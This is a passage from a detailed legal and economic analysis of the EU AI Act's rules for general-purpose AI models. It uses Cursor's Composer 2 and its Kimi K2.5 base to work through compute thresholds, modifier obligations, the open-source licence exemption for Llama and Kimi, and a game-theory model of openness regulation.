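A modifier therefore crosses the line when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

The Commission gives three reasons for treating such a modifier as a provider. Authorities and downstream providers may need to know how the model has changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of data, which raises copyright questions of its own. And if the original was a systemic-risk model, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how a change of this size would affect the risk.

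Applying the trigger to Composer 2 requires only the base model's share of total compute, not the absolute amounts. If the base accounts for a quarter of the total, Cursor's share is three times the base, or nine times the trigger. Robinson's figure could be badly wrong and Cursor would still exceed the trigger, unless the base accounted for at least three quarters of the total. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion and called it primarily forward-looking. Composer 2 exceeded it by a wide margin eight months later.

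### When the original compute is unknown

Many modifiers do not know how much compute went into the original model. If they cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

The two values differ by a factor of 100, and the lower one can be severe for a company that modifies a large model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15.5 trillion tokens, a modifier that knew this could train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. Without that figure, the modifier would reach the fallback trigger after about 174 billion tokens, a thirtieth as many. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, but the original provider gains nothing by publishing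 it.

Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below both limits. The firm in Lyon that trained a Californian model on employment documents might use a billion tokens. Training a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lower fallback value.

### What Cursor would owe as a provider

Cursor uses Composer 2 in its own product, and under recital 97 a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into a system it sells. The usual duties would then apply, but the European Commission follows recital 109, which limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Cursor would have to document its own training and test results, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. As a company from outside the EU, it would also need a representative there.

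Limiting the duties in this way spares modifiers from describing training they did not carry out and may know little about, on the assumption that someone else has described it. But Moonshot may not have to describe it if Kimi K2.5 qualifies for the open-source exemption, which depends partly on its licence. Neither company would then have to write technical documentation of how Moonshot trained and tested the base model.

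Cursor could try to avoid these duties by arguing that Composer 2's tasks are too narrow for a general-purpose model. In its report, Cursor calls the model specialised and describes training aimed entirely at coding. But the argument is weaker than it was for ESM3, because programming is itself a broad activity and Composer 2 also answers questions in English, writes plans, searches the web and analyses data.

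### Whether the total passes 10^25 FLOP

The larger question is whether Composer 2 is a systemic-risk model. The one-third rule cannot settle this. The European Commission lets a modified model inherit systemic-risk status only if the original had it, and training Kimi K2.5 alone probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. Composer 2's own total training compute would have to reach that threshold.

That total includes the compute used to train the base model. In its annex on counting compute, the Commission tells providers who start from existing weights to include the compute that produced them, and the Act itself refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Cursor might object that its duties cover only its own modification, but that limit concerns what it must document.

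The usual approximation, 6 × P × D, needs an adjustment here because Kimi K2.5 is not a dense model. It uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. With all 1.04 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the formula would give nearly 10^26 FLOP, about 32 times too much. With the active parameters it gives:

B ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

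If this is a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the whole model took about 1.2 × 10^25, slightly more than the 10^25 threshold.

The token count is an assumption. If the base accounts for one quarter of the total compute, the total passes 10^25 FLOP when Moonshot's token count exceeds about 13 trillion. That is not an unusual amount, since the Commission's list of much smaller models includes one trained on 18 trillion tokens and two trained on 36 trillion. Any further training of the base would raise both the base compute and the total. At 31 trillion tokens, the base would come to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total to 2.4 × 10^25.

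The result is more sensitive to the base's share, which Robinson qualified with "roughly". The table keeps the base at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and varies that share.

| Base's share of the total | Cursor's compute, as a multiple of the one-third trigger | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 25% | 9 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 12 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 15% | 17 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

Cursor is a provider in every row, but at 30% the model falls just below the systemic-risk threshold. The last row fits Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same base and released in May 2026. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), puts Cursor's own share of that model's compute at 85%. If both figures are about right, Composer 2.5 is a much clearer case than Composer 2.

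The permitted error of 30% of the reported amount makes Composer 2 even harder to classify. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Cursor could in good faith have reported as little as 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, or as much as 1.7 × 10^25. The Commission also expects providers to monitor their actual use during training, so a low early estimate would not protect Cursor indefinitely. However, Cursor would have to report the total honestly, and only Cursor, with help from Moonshot and Fireworks, could calculate it.

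Above the threshold, Cursor would take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models. It could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2 did not match the most advanced models. The Commission would consider how far the compute exceeded the threshold, which favours Cursor, and the model's test results, which make the rebuttal harder. Cursor advertises Composer 2 as "a frontier-level coding model", and on Cursor's own benchmark it scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Cursor's best reply would be that this shows strength only in programming.

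### Which operations count

The European Commission defines training compute narrowly for ordinary models and broadly for those with systemic risk. Cursor's report describes enough of the training to show where the two counts differ.

| Part of the work | Ordinary count | Systemic-risk count |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Included | Included |
| Adjusting parameters during reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
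| Generating the attempts for reinforcement learning | Unclear | Probably included |
| Trial runs of the training method on a smaller Qwen model | Left out | Left out |
| Testing the model during training | Left out | Left out |

The trial runs don't count because they improved Composer 2 only through what Cursor's researchers learned from them, and the tests don't count because they served to measure the model. Cursor ran parts of the training in low-precision four-bit and eight-bit formats, which use far fewer resources than the usual ones, but this doesn't lower the count because the Commission counts every operation equally.

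The compute used to generate the attempts is the hardest to classify. Without the attempts there would be nothing to score, and so no adjustment to make, but generating them does not itself change the parameters. The broader count probably includes this compute, because the attempts are much like private synthetic data. The narrower count covers only compute "directly contributing" to changes in the parameters, a phrase that could be read to include or exclude it.

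A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on whether generation is counted. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six more, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the compute in reinforcement learning if the developer trains on every token. In the extreme case where all of Cursor's 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP went on reinforcement learning and Robinson's figure includes generation, about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP went on generating text. Excluding that would reduce the model's total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold. The real reduction would be smaller, since Cursor also did continued pretraining. If Robinson's figure excludes generation, counting it would push the total further above the threshold.

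The two definitions also make the one-third rule hard to apply. A modifier could end up counting its own compute broadly, because the new model may be in the systemic-risk class, and comparing it with a figure for the original model that the Commission counts narrowly. Cursor is a provider under either definition because it used nine times the trigger amount, but for a company at 35% of the original compute, the choice of definition could determine whether it becomes a provider.

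### Distillation, merging and models without a provider

Suppose Cursor had trained a new network to imitate Kimi's answers instead of starting from Kimi's weights. This would be distillation, so under the European Commission's rules Kimi's own training compute would not count. Cursor would have to count the compute used to generate the answers if it kept them private, but generating a trillion tokens with Kimi K2.5 would take only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If Cursor had used the same 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the new network, its total would be about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold.

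A new network trained to copy a model's behaviour would start with random weights and might need far more compute to match Composer 2. Still, a company near the threshold has an incentive to copy a model's behaviour instead of its weights.

Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The Commission counts the training compute of both. Perhaps a few minutes' work could therefore turn two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each into one of 1.2 × 10^25, which the law presumes to be a systemic-risk model. It is uncertain whether the person who merged them becomes the new model's provider. The one-third rule depends on the compute "used for the modification", and the Commission does not explain whether this includes the training of the second model or only the averaging.

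An ordinary modification can fall into a similar gap. If a base model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. That is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the law would presume the modified model to be among the most capable in the world. But the modifier has used only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule. The original provider did not make this version and has no duty to assess it, which leaves the version with no provider under that rule.

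Several small modifications can also add up. If three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would together nearly double the total compute without any of them exceeding the threshold. Because the compute criterion is only indicative, the Commission could address both examples by applying its underlying test, which is whether there is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It would then need a way to recognise a significant change without counting operations.

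### Changed behaviour as the test

In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) look for such a method. They start from the view that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest asking how differently the model behaves after the change, because some large changes don't affect behaviour, for example when engineers rewrite the software so that the same calculations run faster.

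Pacchiardi and colleagues considered borrowing the concept of "substantial modification" that EU law already applies to high-risk AI systems. A change to such a system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. General-purpose models have no intended purpose, so the last part of the test cannot apply to them. Planning ahead is more promising. A provider might show before release that a given amount of fine-tuning could change behaviour only within certain limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can show this and doubt that one will appear soon.

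The remaining option is to measure the change after the model has been modified, which Pacchiardi and colleagues would do in one of two ways. An evaluator can test both versions and compare either their profiles of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that averages conceal, since two models may both get 70% of the questions right but fail on different ones. The second way takes fewer resources and uses proxies such as the fine-tuning method, the amount of data or the compute. The one-third rule is such a proxy. Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments to establish how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour, and the Commission presents no such evidence for the figure of one third. The researchers do not propose a threshold either, because they regard that as a choice for lawyers and policymakers.

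The scores in Cursor's report show what a behavioural comparison might look like. The result of such a comparison depends partly on the choice of harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's private test) | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
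| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software faults) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 is plainly a different model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it improved by either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose figure for Kimi is used. Composer 2 has an advantage on CursorBench because Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same harness. All three tests also concern programming, so they don't measure whether Cursor's training changed the model's knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to help with a cyberattack, which are the changes that matter most for systemic risk.

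Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Cursor measured both the average score and the best score out of several attempts. If training had only improved reliability, the best score should have stayed the same, but both increased. This supports the view that Cursor added capability, though the measurements cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the full change from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.

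A behavioural test would be most useful for small modifications that have a large effect. For example, a modifier might train Kimi K2.5 on 100 million tokens about chemical weapons. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that this sort of training could alter a model's risk profile. But it would take only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than the one-third trigger, so the compute rule would not cover it. For a large commercial project like Composer 2, the two tests give the same result, and compute is far easier to check.

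Another practical drawback of behavioural testing is that a company learns the result only after it has changed the model, whereas Cursor could have calculated its compute ratio while planning the project. A small company would also have to run a full set of tests on two models just to learn whether it had any duties, a burden that the Commission set out to avoid. Using compute as the general rule and behavioural tests for suspicious cases would suit both situations, and the current guidelines leave room for this.

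### Who would notice an undisclosed base

All of these calculations depend on knowing that Composer 2 was built on a base model. Hiding the base could have affected the systemic-risk class. By the estimate above, Cursor's own share was 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total passes 10^25 only when Kimi's 3.0 × 10^24 is added, so an authority that did not know about the base would have seen a model below the threshold. Cursor would still have been a provider, since a company that claims to have trained a model from scratch is the provider of all of it.

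In March 2026 the people best placed to know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 were at Cursor, Moonshot and Fireworks. Chapter V did not require Moonshot or Fireworks to report that somebody had built on the model, and both had a commercial interest in the partnership. An outsider quickly discovered the base, which is some comfort, but Composer 2 was a prominent product with, by Tunguz's account, more than a million daily users. Outsiders would be much less curious about a model inside a bank's internal software. They also could not identify a model's base by inspecting its weights if its maker had not published them.

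The AI Office has gained better tools since then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article, the lawyer Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The whistleblower tool seems the most useful for this problem, because employees know which weights a training run started from. The AI Office can also require a provider to explain how it estimated its compute. Comparing models' individual answers, as Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, might also help, since a model that makes the same unusual mistakes as Kimi K2.5 was probably built from it. But the AI Office would first need a reason to suspect a particular company.

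Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that two committees of the US House of Representatives spent months investigating US companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor, which SpaceX had bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The committees cared about where the base model came from, while the EU rules concern how much of the final model it accounts for.

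By then Cursor was no longer secretive about its base model. Its product page names Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5 and announces a much larger model. Cursor is training this model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, training will take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new model will exceed the systemic-risk threshold despite any uncertainty about the base or how compute is counted.

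## The Llama and Kimi licences and the test for open source

Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and whether Moonshot has to document how it trained Kimi K2.5 depends on the AI Act's open-source exemption. Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), the exemption depends on the terms of the licence and on what the provider publishes alongside the weights, so publishing the weights or calling the model open source is not enough. Under recital 103, the provider also must not charge for the model.

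### Duties that go and duties that stay

A provider that qualifies does not have to prepare documentation for the AI Office or for downstream providers, or appoint an EU representative. According to the European Commission, the documentation for the AI Office would otherwise cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption.

The provider of an open-source model must still have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining under EU law, and must publish a summary of the model's training content using the AI Office's template. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, explains how much detail the summary needs. Providers have to disclose publicly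 available datasets in full, but a general description is enough for private datasets, and licensed data needs only limited detail.

In recital 102, lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. That transparency does not extend to the training data, so the copyright duties still apply.

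The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and the European Commission says only that an open licence is "not sufficient" to excuse their providers. A fuller reason is that an authority that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a hospital network needs the provider's test results, which the weights do not contain, and needs them before anyone downloads the model.

The most capable open-weight models are close to this limit or past it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption stops where frontier releases begin. Meta had not then decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. By the usual rough approximation for training compute, Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens, so its licence almost certainly makes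 no difference. The model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has 42 billion active parameters and would need about 40 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If it activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2.5, 3%, it would need about 19 trillion tokens.

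### The test, step by step

The licence comes first. It has to give everyone four rights, and the European Commission defines each of them:

- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use or charge for it. It may insist on attribution, and on people passing the model on under the same or comparable terms.
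- **Modification:** anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution:** anyone can pass on the model or an altered version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the authors and keeping the copyright notice.

A licence that lacks any of these rights fails the test for open source. The Commission gives four examples of disqualifying terms: restriction to non-commercial or research use, bans on redistribution, restrictions that apply above a certain number of users, and requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

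The next step is monetisation, which the Commission defines broadly. A provider monetises a model if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, requires users to buy support without which the model would not work, or offers the model only on its own website, where users have to pay or look at advertisements. Collecting personal data also counts, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing from it. Under this definition, a company that requires an email address before each download and uses the addresses to sell cloud services has monetised the model.

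Selling optional extras, such as support, plug-ins or a premium version, does not count as monetisation as long as the model remains free and usable without them. A provider can therefore sell access through an API and still be exempt if people can also download the weights for free. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's category for the smallest firms, do not count as monetisation either.

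Last, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and how to use it. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. A provider that published only the weights would fail the test, even if its licence qualified.

### Four releases under the test

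The table applies the test to four kinds of release. It assumes that each model is general-purpose and below the systemic-risk class.

| Release | The four rights | Monetisation | Weights and information | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence | All granted | None, if the provider attaches no charge elsewhere | Public weights; the provider must add the rest | Yes, if the information is complete |
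| Llama 4, under Meta's own licence | Companies with over 700 million users need Meta's permission; EU companies lack rights to multimodal models | Possible, since Meta sets the terms for the largest companies | Public weights | No |
| Kimi K2.5, under a modified MIT licence | All granted, but large businesses must display the model's name | None in the licence | Public weights | Probably |
| A model under a research-only licence | No commercial use | Yes, if the provider sells commercial licences | Varies | No |

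The licences in the first row are the easiest to classify. Osborne and colleagues expect MIT and Apache 2.0 to pass, along with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. A current example is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). If the model is dense, Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold, so it is very likely eligible for the exemption.

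SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* records that Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only and allowed commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. A research-only licence rules out the open-source exemption, but under Article 2(6) the Act does not apply at all to a model developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university could therefore fail the open-source test and still have no obligations under the Act. A company that offered a free research version to attract paying customers would have to meet the obligations in full.

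### The Llama licence

Under section 2 of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse. This condition is almost exactly the Commission's example of a restriction based on the number of users.

Few companies are that large. Meta also counts users only once, so a start-up that grows past the limit later keeps its rights. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause with its own release date, so Meta counts again for every version. The clause still fails the Commission's test even if it is aimed at a handful of rivals and hardly affects anyone else, because the Commission makes no allowance for restrictions that affect only a few companies.

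Other terms also cause trouble. A company of any size that distributes Llama 4 or a product containing it must prominently display "Built with Llama", which is ordinary attribution. But a company that trains a different model on text generated by Llama 4 and distributes that model must begin that model's name with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights, which looks more like advertising than credit. The licence also ends if the user sues Meta, claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's intellectual property. A newspaper that used Llama 4 and brought such a claim over its articles would lose the licence on the day it filed.

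Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* accurately describes the Llama licence as "bespoke commercial" in response to the question of whether the models are open source. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October under a different licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. If the other developers have to pay, Meta is monetising the model. Meta has chosen a standard open-source licence for its small model and its own terms for the large one.

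### Kimi's display duty

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is the very permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Commercial products or services that use the model or anything derived from it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

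The Commission's guidelines support two readings of this duty. It is a form of attribution, which the Commission allows. But it applies only above a certain scale, and the Commission lists restrictions triggered by the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. The revenue threshold applies to many more companies than Meta's threshold of 700 million users, since $20 million a month is only $240 million a year.

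Moonshot's condition is better read as an attribution requirement. In the Commission's example, a company that grows past a size limit needs a further licence. A company that outgrows Moonshot's limits can keep using, changing and distributing the model without further permission or payment, as long as it gives credit. It would also be odd to accept a duty to give credit that applies to everyone but reject one that exempts small firms.

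The counterargument is that a label on the screen of a product with 100 million users is worth a good deal of money, unlike a copyright notice kept in a file, which is the Commission's usual example of attribution. But the recital on monetisation refers to monetary compensation, and publicity is hard to fit under that. The exemption would be more doubtful if Moonshot sold large companies the right to leave its name out. Moonshot described its arrangement with Cursor as a commercial partnership, so separate terms may exist, but nobody has to buy them to use the model. Moonshot can probably claim the exemption for Kimi K2.5, but it could not be certain without a decision from the Commission or the Court of Justice.

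### Where safety limits fit

Many developers forbid harmful uses of their models. Any such ban breaks a literal reading of the rule that users must be free to use the model for any purpose, so in paragraph 84 the European Commission makes an exception for licences that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate and based on objective criteria, and must not unfairly single out categories of users.

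A developer who took the MIT licence and added a ban on making biological weapons would very likely pass the test. Meta's ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure is a harder case. Meta gives the example of an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid. The danger is real, and the ban depends on the activity, so the company may use Llama for other work. But the ban applies however carefully the company tests the system, which makes it difficult to call proportionate.

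Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits generating fake reviews. Fake reviews defraud customers, but it is a stretch to call them a significant risk to public safety. The Commission does not explain whether a single excessive prohibition in a long policy disqualifies the whole licence. This hardly matters for Llama 4, because the clause on large companies disqualifies its licence by itself, but it matters a lot to a developer whose licence has no other defect.

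Osborne and colleagues read the Commission's list of disqualifying terms as covering acceptable-use restrictions in general, with paragraph 84 as a qualification, but the list does not mention such restrictions. Three organisations close to open-source development have therefore read the list more strictly than its wording suggests, which is some evidence that ordinary developers will find it confusing.

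### Excluding the EU

Licence terms can also change who counts as the provider. If a developer excludes the EU market, any company that still builds the model into a product for the EU takes on the provider's duties. Under paragraph 59 of the guidelines, the developer must make the exclusion "in a clear and unequivocal way", and it must cover both distribution and use, including integration into products meant for the EU.

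The integrating company would be much worse off than a modifier such as Cursor, because the Commission limits a modifier's duties to its own changes but sets no such limit for an integrator. The integrator would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. The open-source exemption would not apply, because a licence that excludes the EU does not give everyone the right to use the model. The company would probably also breach the licence.

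The Llama terms seem at first to contain an exclusion of this kind. Meta's use policy grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta attributed the restriction to regulatory uncertainty around the AI Act.

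But the restriction applies only to developers. Meta confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing these models there, and that its EU customers may use them. The firm in Lyon could not build a photo-sorting app on Llama 4, but it could buy one from a firm in Boston, even if that firm's engineers wrote it in an EU office. Meta gives the same answer for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, the other versions with such a restriction. The Llama 4 licence even names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area.

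None of these Llama terms therefore meets the condition in paragraph 59, and Meta remains the provider when the Boston firm sells its app in France. The restriction denies European developers access to the models but does not relieve Meta of its duties. It is also another reason Llama 4 fails the open-source test, since the right to use the model depends on where a company is based.

### What a downstream provider does without

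The exemption relieves the model's provider of work, and some of that work then falls on the companies that build on the model. Suppose the Dutch software house bases its CV sorter on Kimi K2.5. It will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, and if Moonshot is exempt, it has no right to the documentation that Article 53(1)(b) would otherwise give it. Some of the same information has to be public anyway:

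| What the software house may need to know | From an ordinary provider | From an exempt provider |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, inputs and outputs | In the documentation | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
| Capabilities and limitations | In the documentation | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
| How to build the model into a system | In the documentation | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
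| Type and origin of the training data | In the documentation | Partly, in the public summary |
| How the provider selected and cleaned the data | In the documentation | Only as far as the summary covers it |

The gap is mostly about data. If the CV sorter ranks women lower for engineering jobs, the software house will want to know whether Kimi's training data or its own data is the cause. The public summary has a section on how the provider processed the data, but it is a plain narrative for general readers, and providers can describe private datasets in vague terms.

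Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office about a model's provider, but only about an infringement, and an exempt provider does not infringe the Act by withholding documentation. The software house could still argue that the provider did not qualify for the exemption, for instance because of a term in the licence. The wording of Moonshot's display clause could therefore matter even to a company that will never have 100 million users.

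An open-weight model partly makes up for this, because the software house can run as many tests as it likes on its own computers, correct some faults by further training and keep the same version for years. That is a decent argument for requiring documents mainly from closed providers, though testing cannot reveal where the training data came from.

A model with a more restrictive licence can therefore come with more documentation. Because the Llama licence fails the test, Meta must give documentation to companies that build on Llama, although it has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Moonshot, whose licence is far more generous, probably doesn't have to give any to companies that build on Kimi.

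### Too strict or too easy

Open-source developers have reason to find the test strict and unclear. The Commission describes no procedure for approving a licence in advance, so developers have to judge their own terms and risk a fine if they are wrong. The safest course is to use a standard licence and drop any safety limits, which is unlikely to be what the Commission wants.

Osborne and colleagues identify an even earlier uncertainty, over whether a person who uploads a model is a provider. That person is a provider only if the upload happens in the course of a commercial activity, which the AI Act does not define. The Commission's Blue Guide lists factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and it generally excludes hobbyists and charities that do so occasionally. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, stating that supplying open-source software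 without monetising it should not count as commercial. If the same held for models, many volunteers would have no duties under Chapter V and would not need the exemption. Osborne and colleagues consider the comparison suggestive but not binding, and expect case-by-case decisions.

Critics of the industry have the opposite complaint, that companies get credit for openness too easily. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reviews the charge of "open washing", by which companies use the language of open source to look ethical while giving away only what suits them. He quotes the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for software. It requires the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. The Commission's four rights are access, use, modification and distribution. They omit the freedom to study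 how a system works, and the requirement to publish the architecture replaces only part of it.

A developer that publishes its training data, code and test results therefore gets no more relief than one that publishes only weights and a manual. Foster criticises the leading companies but argues that even partial openness has economic value, because other firms can learn from the models, cut their costs and perhaps catch up. His argument supports the first reason in recital 102, innovation, better than the second, transparency.

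The critics' case is strongest against the exemption from keeping documentation for the authorities. Downstream providers at least receive public information that covers much of what they would have been given. The AI Office cannot learn from the weights how much energy the training consumed or which tests the model failed. It can demand information from an exempt provider, but the provider need not have kept the documentation up to date for such a request. The exemption applies equally to a company of Moonshot's size, which could keep such a file at very little cost, and to a few volunteers, for whom it could be a serious burden.

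## An economic model of how openness rules change release decisions

The open-source exemption saves providers some paperwork, which in theory gives developers a reason to release their models openly. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell (2025), calculates when this kind of incentive would change a developer's decision. It uses game theory, which works out what each party would do if it could foresee how the others would respond. The researchers presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The model is a thought experiment whose quantities have no units and do not come from any company's accounts.

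### The players and their payoffs

The game's two players are a maker that has already built a general-purpose model and a specialist that may fine-tune it for a particular field. Before they start, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source (the threshold) and what a maker pays if its model falls short (the penalty). The penalty can be a fine or the cost of duties that apply only to closed models.

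Openness runs from 0, fully closed, to 1, where the maker publishes everything without restrictions. The players then move in this order:

1. They bargain over how to divide the revenue.
2. The maker chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it.

Let a be the model's performance before fine-tuning, b its performance afterwards, x its openness and s the maker's share of the revenue from a fully closed model. Revenue is equal to b. The payoffs are:

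Maker: (ex + s(1 − x))b − ax − cb(1 − x) − p

Specialist: (1 − s(1 − x))b − (b − a)²/x − cbx

The constant e is the maker's gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. The maker pays the penalty p only if x is below the threshold t. By opening the model, the maker gives up revenue and spends more on documentation and release (the term ax), but users take over some of the running costs. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. Its best choice is:

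b = a + x(1 − s(1 − x) − cx)/2

Depending on the threshold and the penalty, the game ends in one of four ways:

- The maker would have met the threshold anyway, so the rule changes nothing.
- The maker opens the model exactly as far as the threshold.
- The maker keeps the model closed and bears the penalty, so the rule costs money without producing any openness.
- Every option loses money, and the maker withdraws the model.

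A maker would not stop just short of the threshold, because one more small step would save it the whole penalty.

### A rule that benefits both players

In one of the paper's examples, the model is weak (a = 0.1), and e (0.1) and c (0.05) are both small. The players agree on the split that maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard assumption called Nash bargaining.

| | No rule | Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 |
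|---|---|---|
| Openness | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Maker's share of closed revenue (s) | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Maker's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The figures in the right-hand column follow from the formulas. The specialist improves the model to 0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6)/2 = 0.2746. The maker then receives 0.448 × 0.2746, or 0.123. After paying 0.060 for the release and 0.0055 in running costs, it has 0.0575 left.

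The maker gains from the penalty even though it never pays it. Without the penalty, a maker with a 97% share would close the model and earn 0.092, leaving the specialist 0.003. The specialist would not accept that, so they split the small revenue from a closed model about equally. A penalty of 0.05 cuts the maker's payoff from closing to 0.042, which is less than it earns by opening. The specialist can therefore grant the large share and rely on the maker to open the model.

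The smallest penalty that has this effect is the difference between the two payoffs, 0.092 − 0.0575, or about 0.035. Qiu and colleagues give a general formula for the break-even penalty, but it assumes the model ends up equally good whether open or closed. In this example the formula gives 0.195, so a penalty of 0.05 would be too small, contrary to their own result.

### Which lever works depends on performance

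The paper's main result is that the model's performance before fine-tuning determines whether the penalty or the threshold matters more. This follows from the same formulas when the maker's share stays at 0.97 and only performance and the threshold change.

| Performance before fine-tuning | Threshold | Maker's payoff if closed, before penalty | Maker's payoff if open | Penalty needed to open the model |
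|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 | −0.10 | No penalty is enough |

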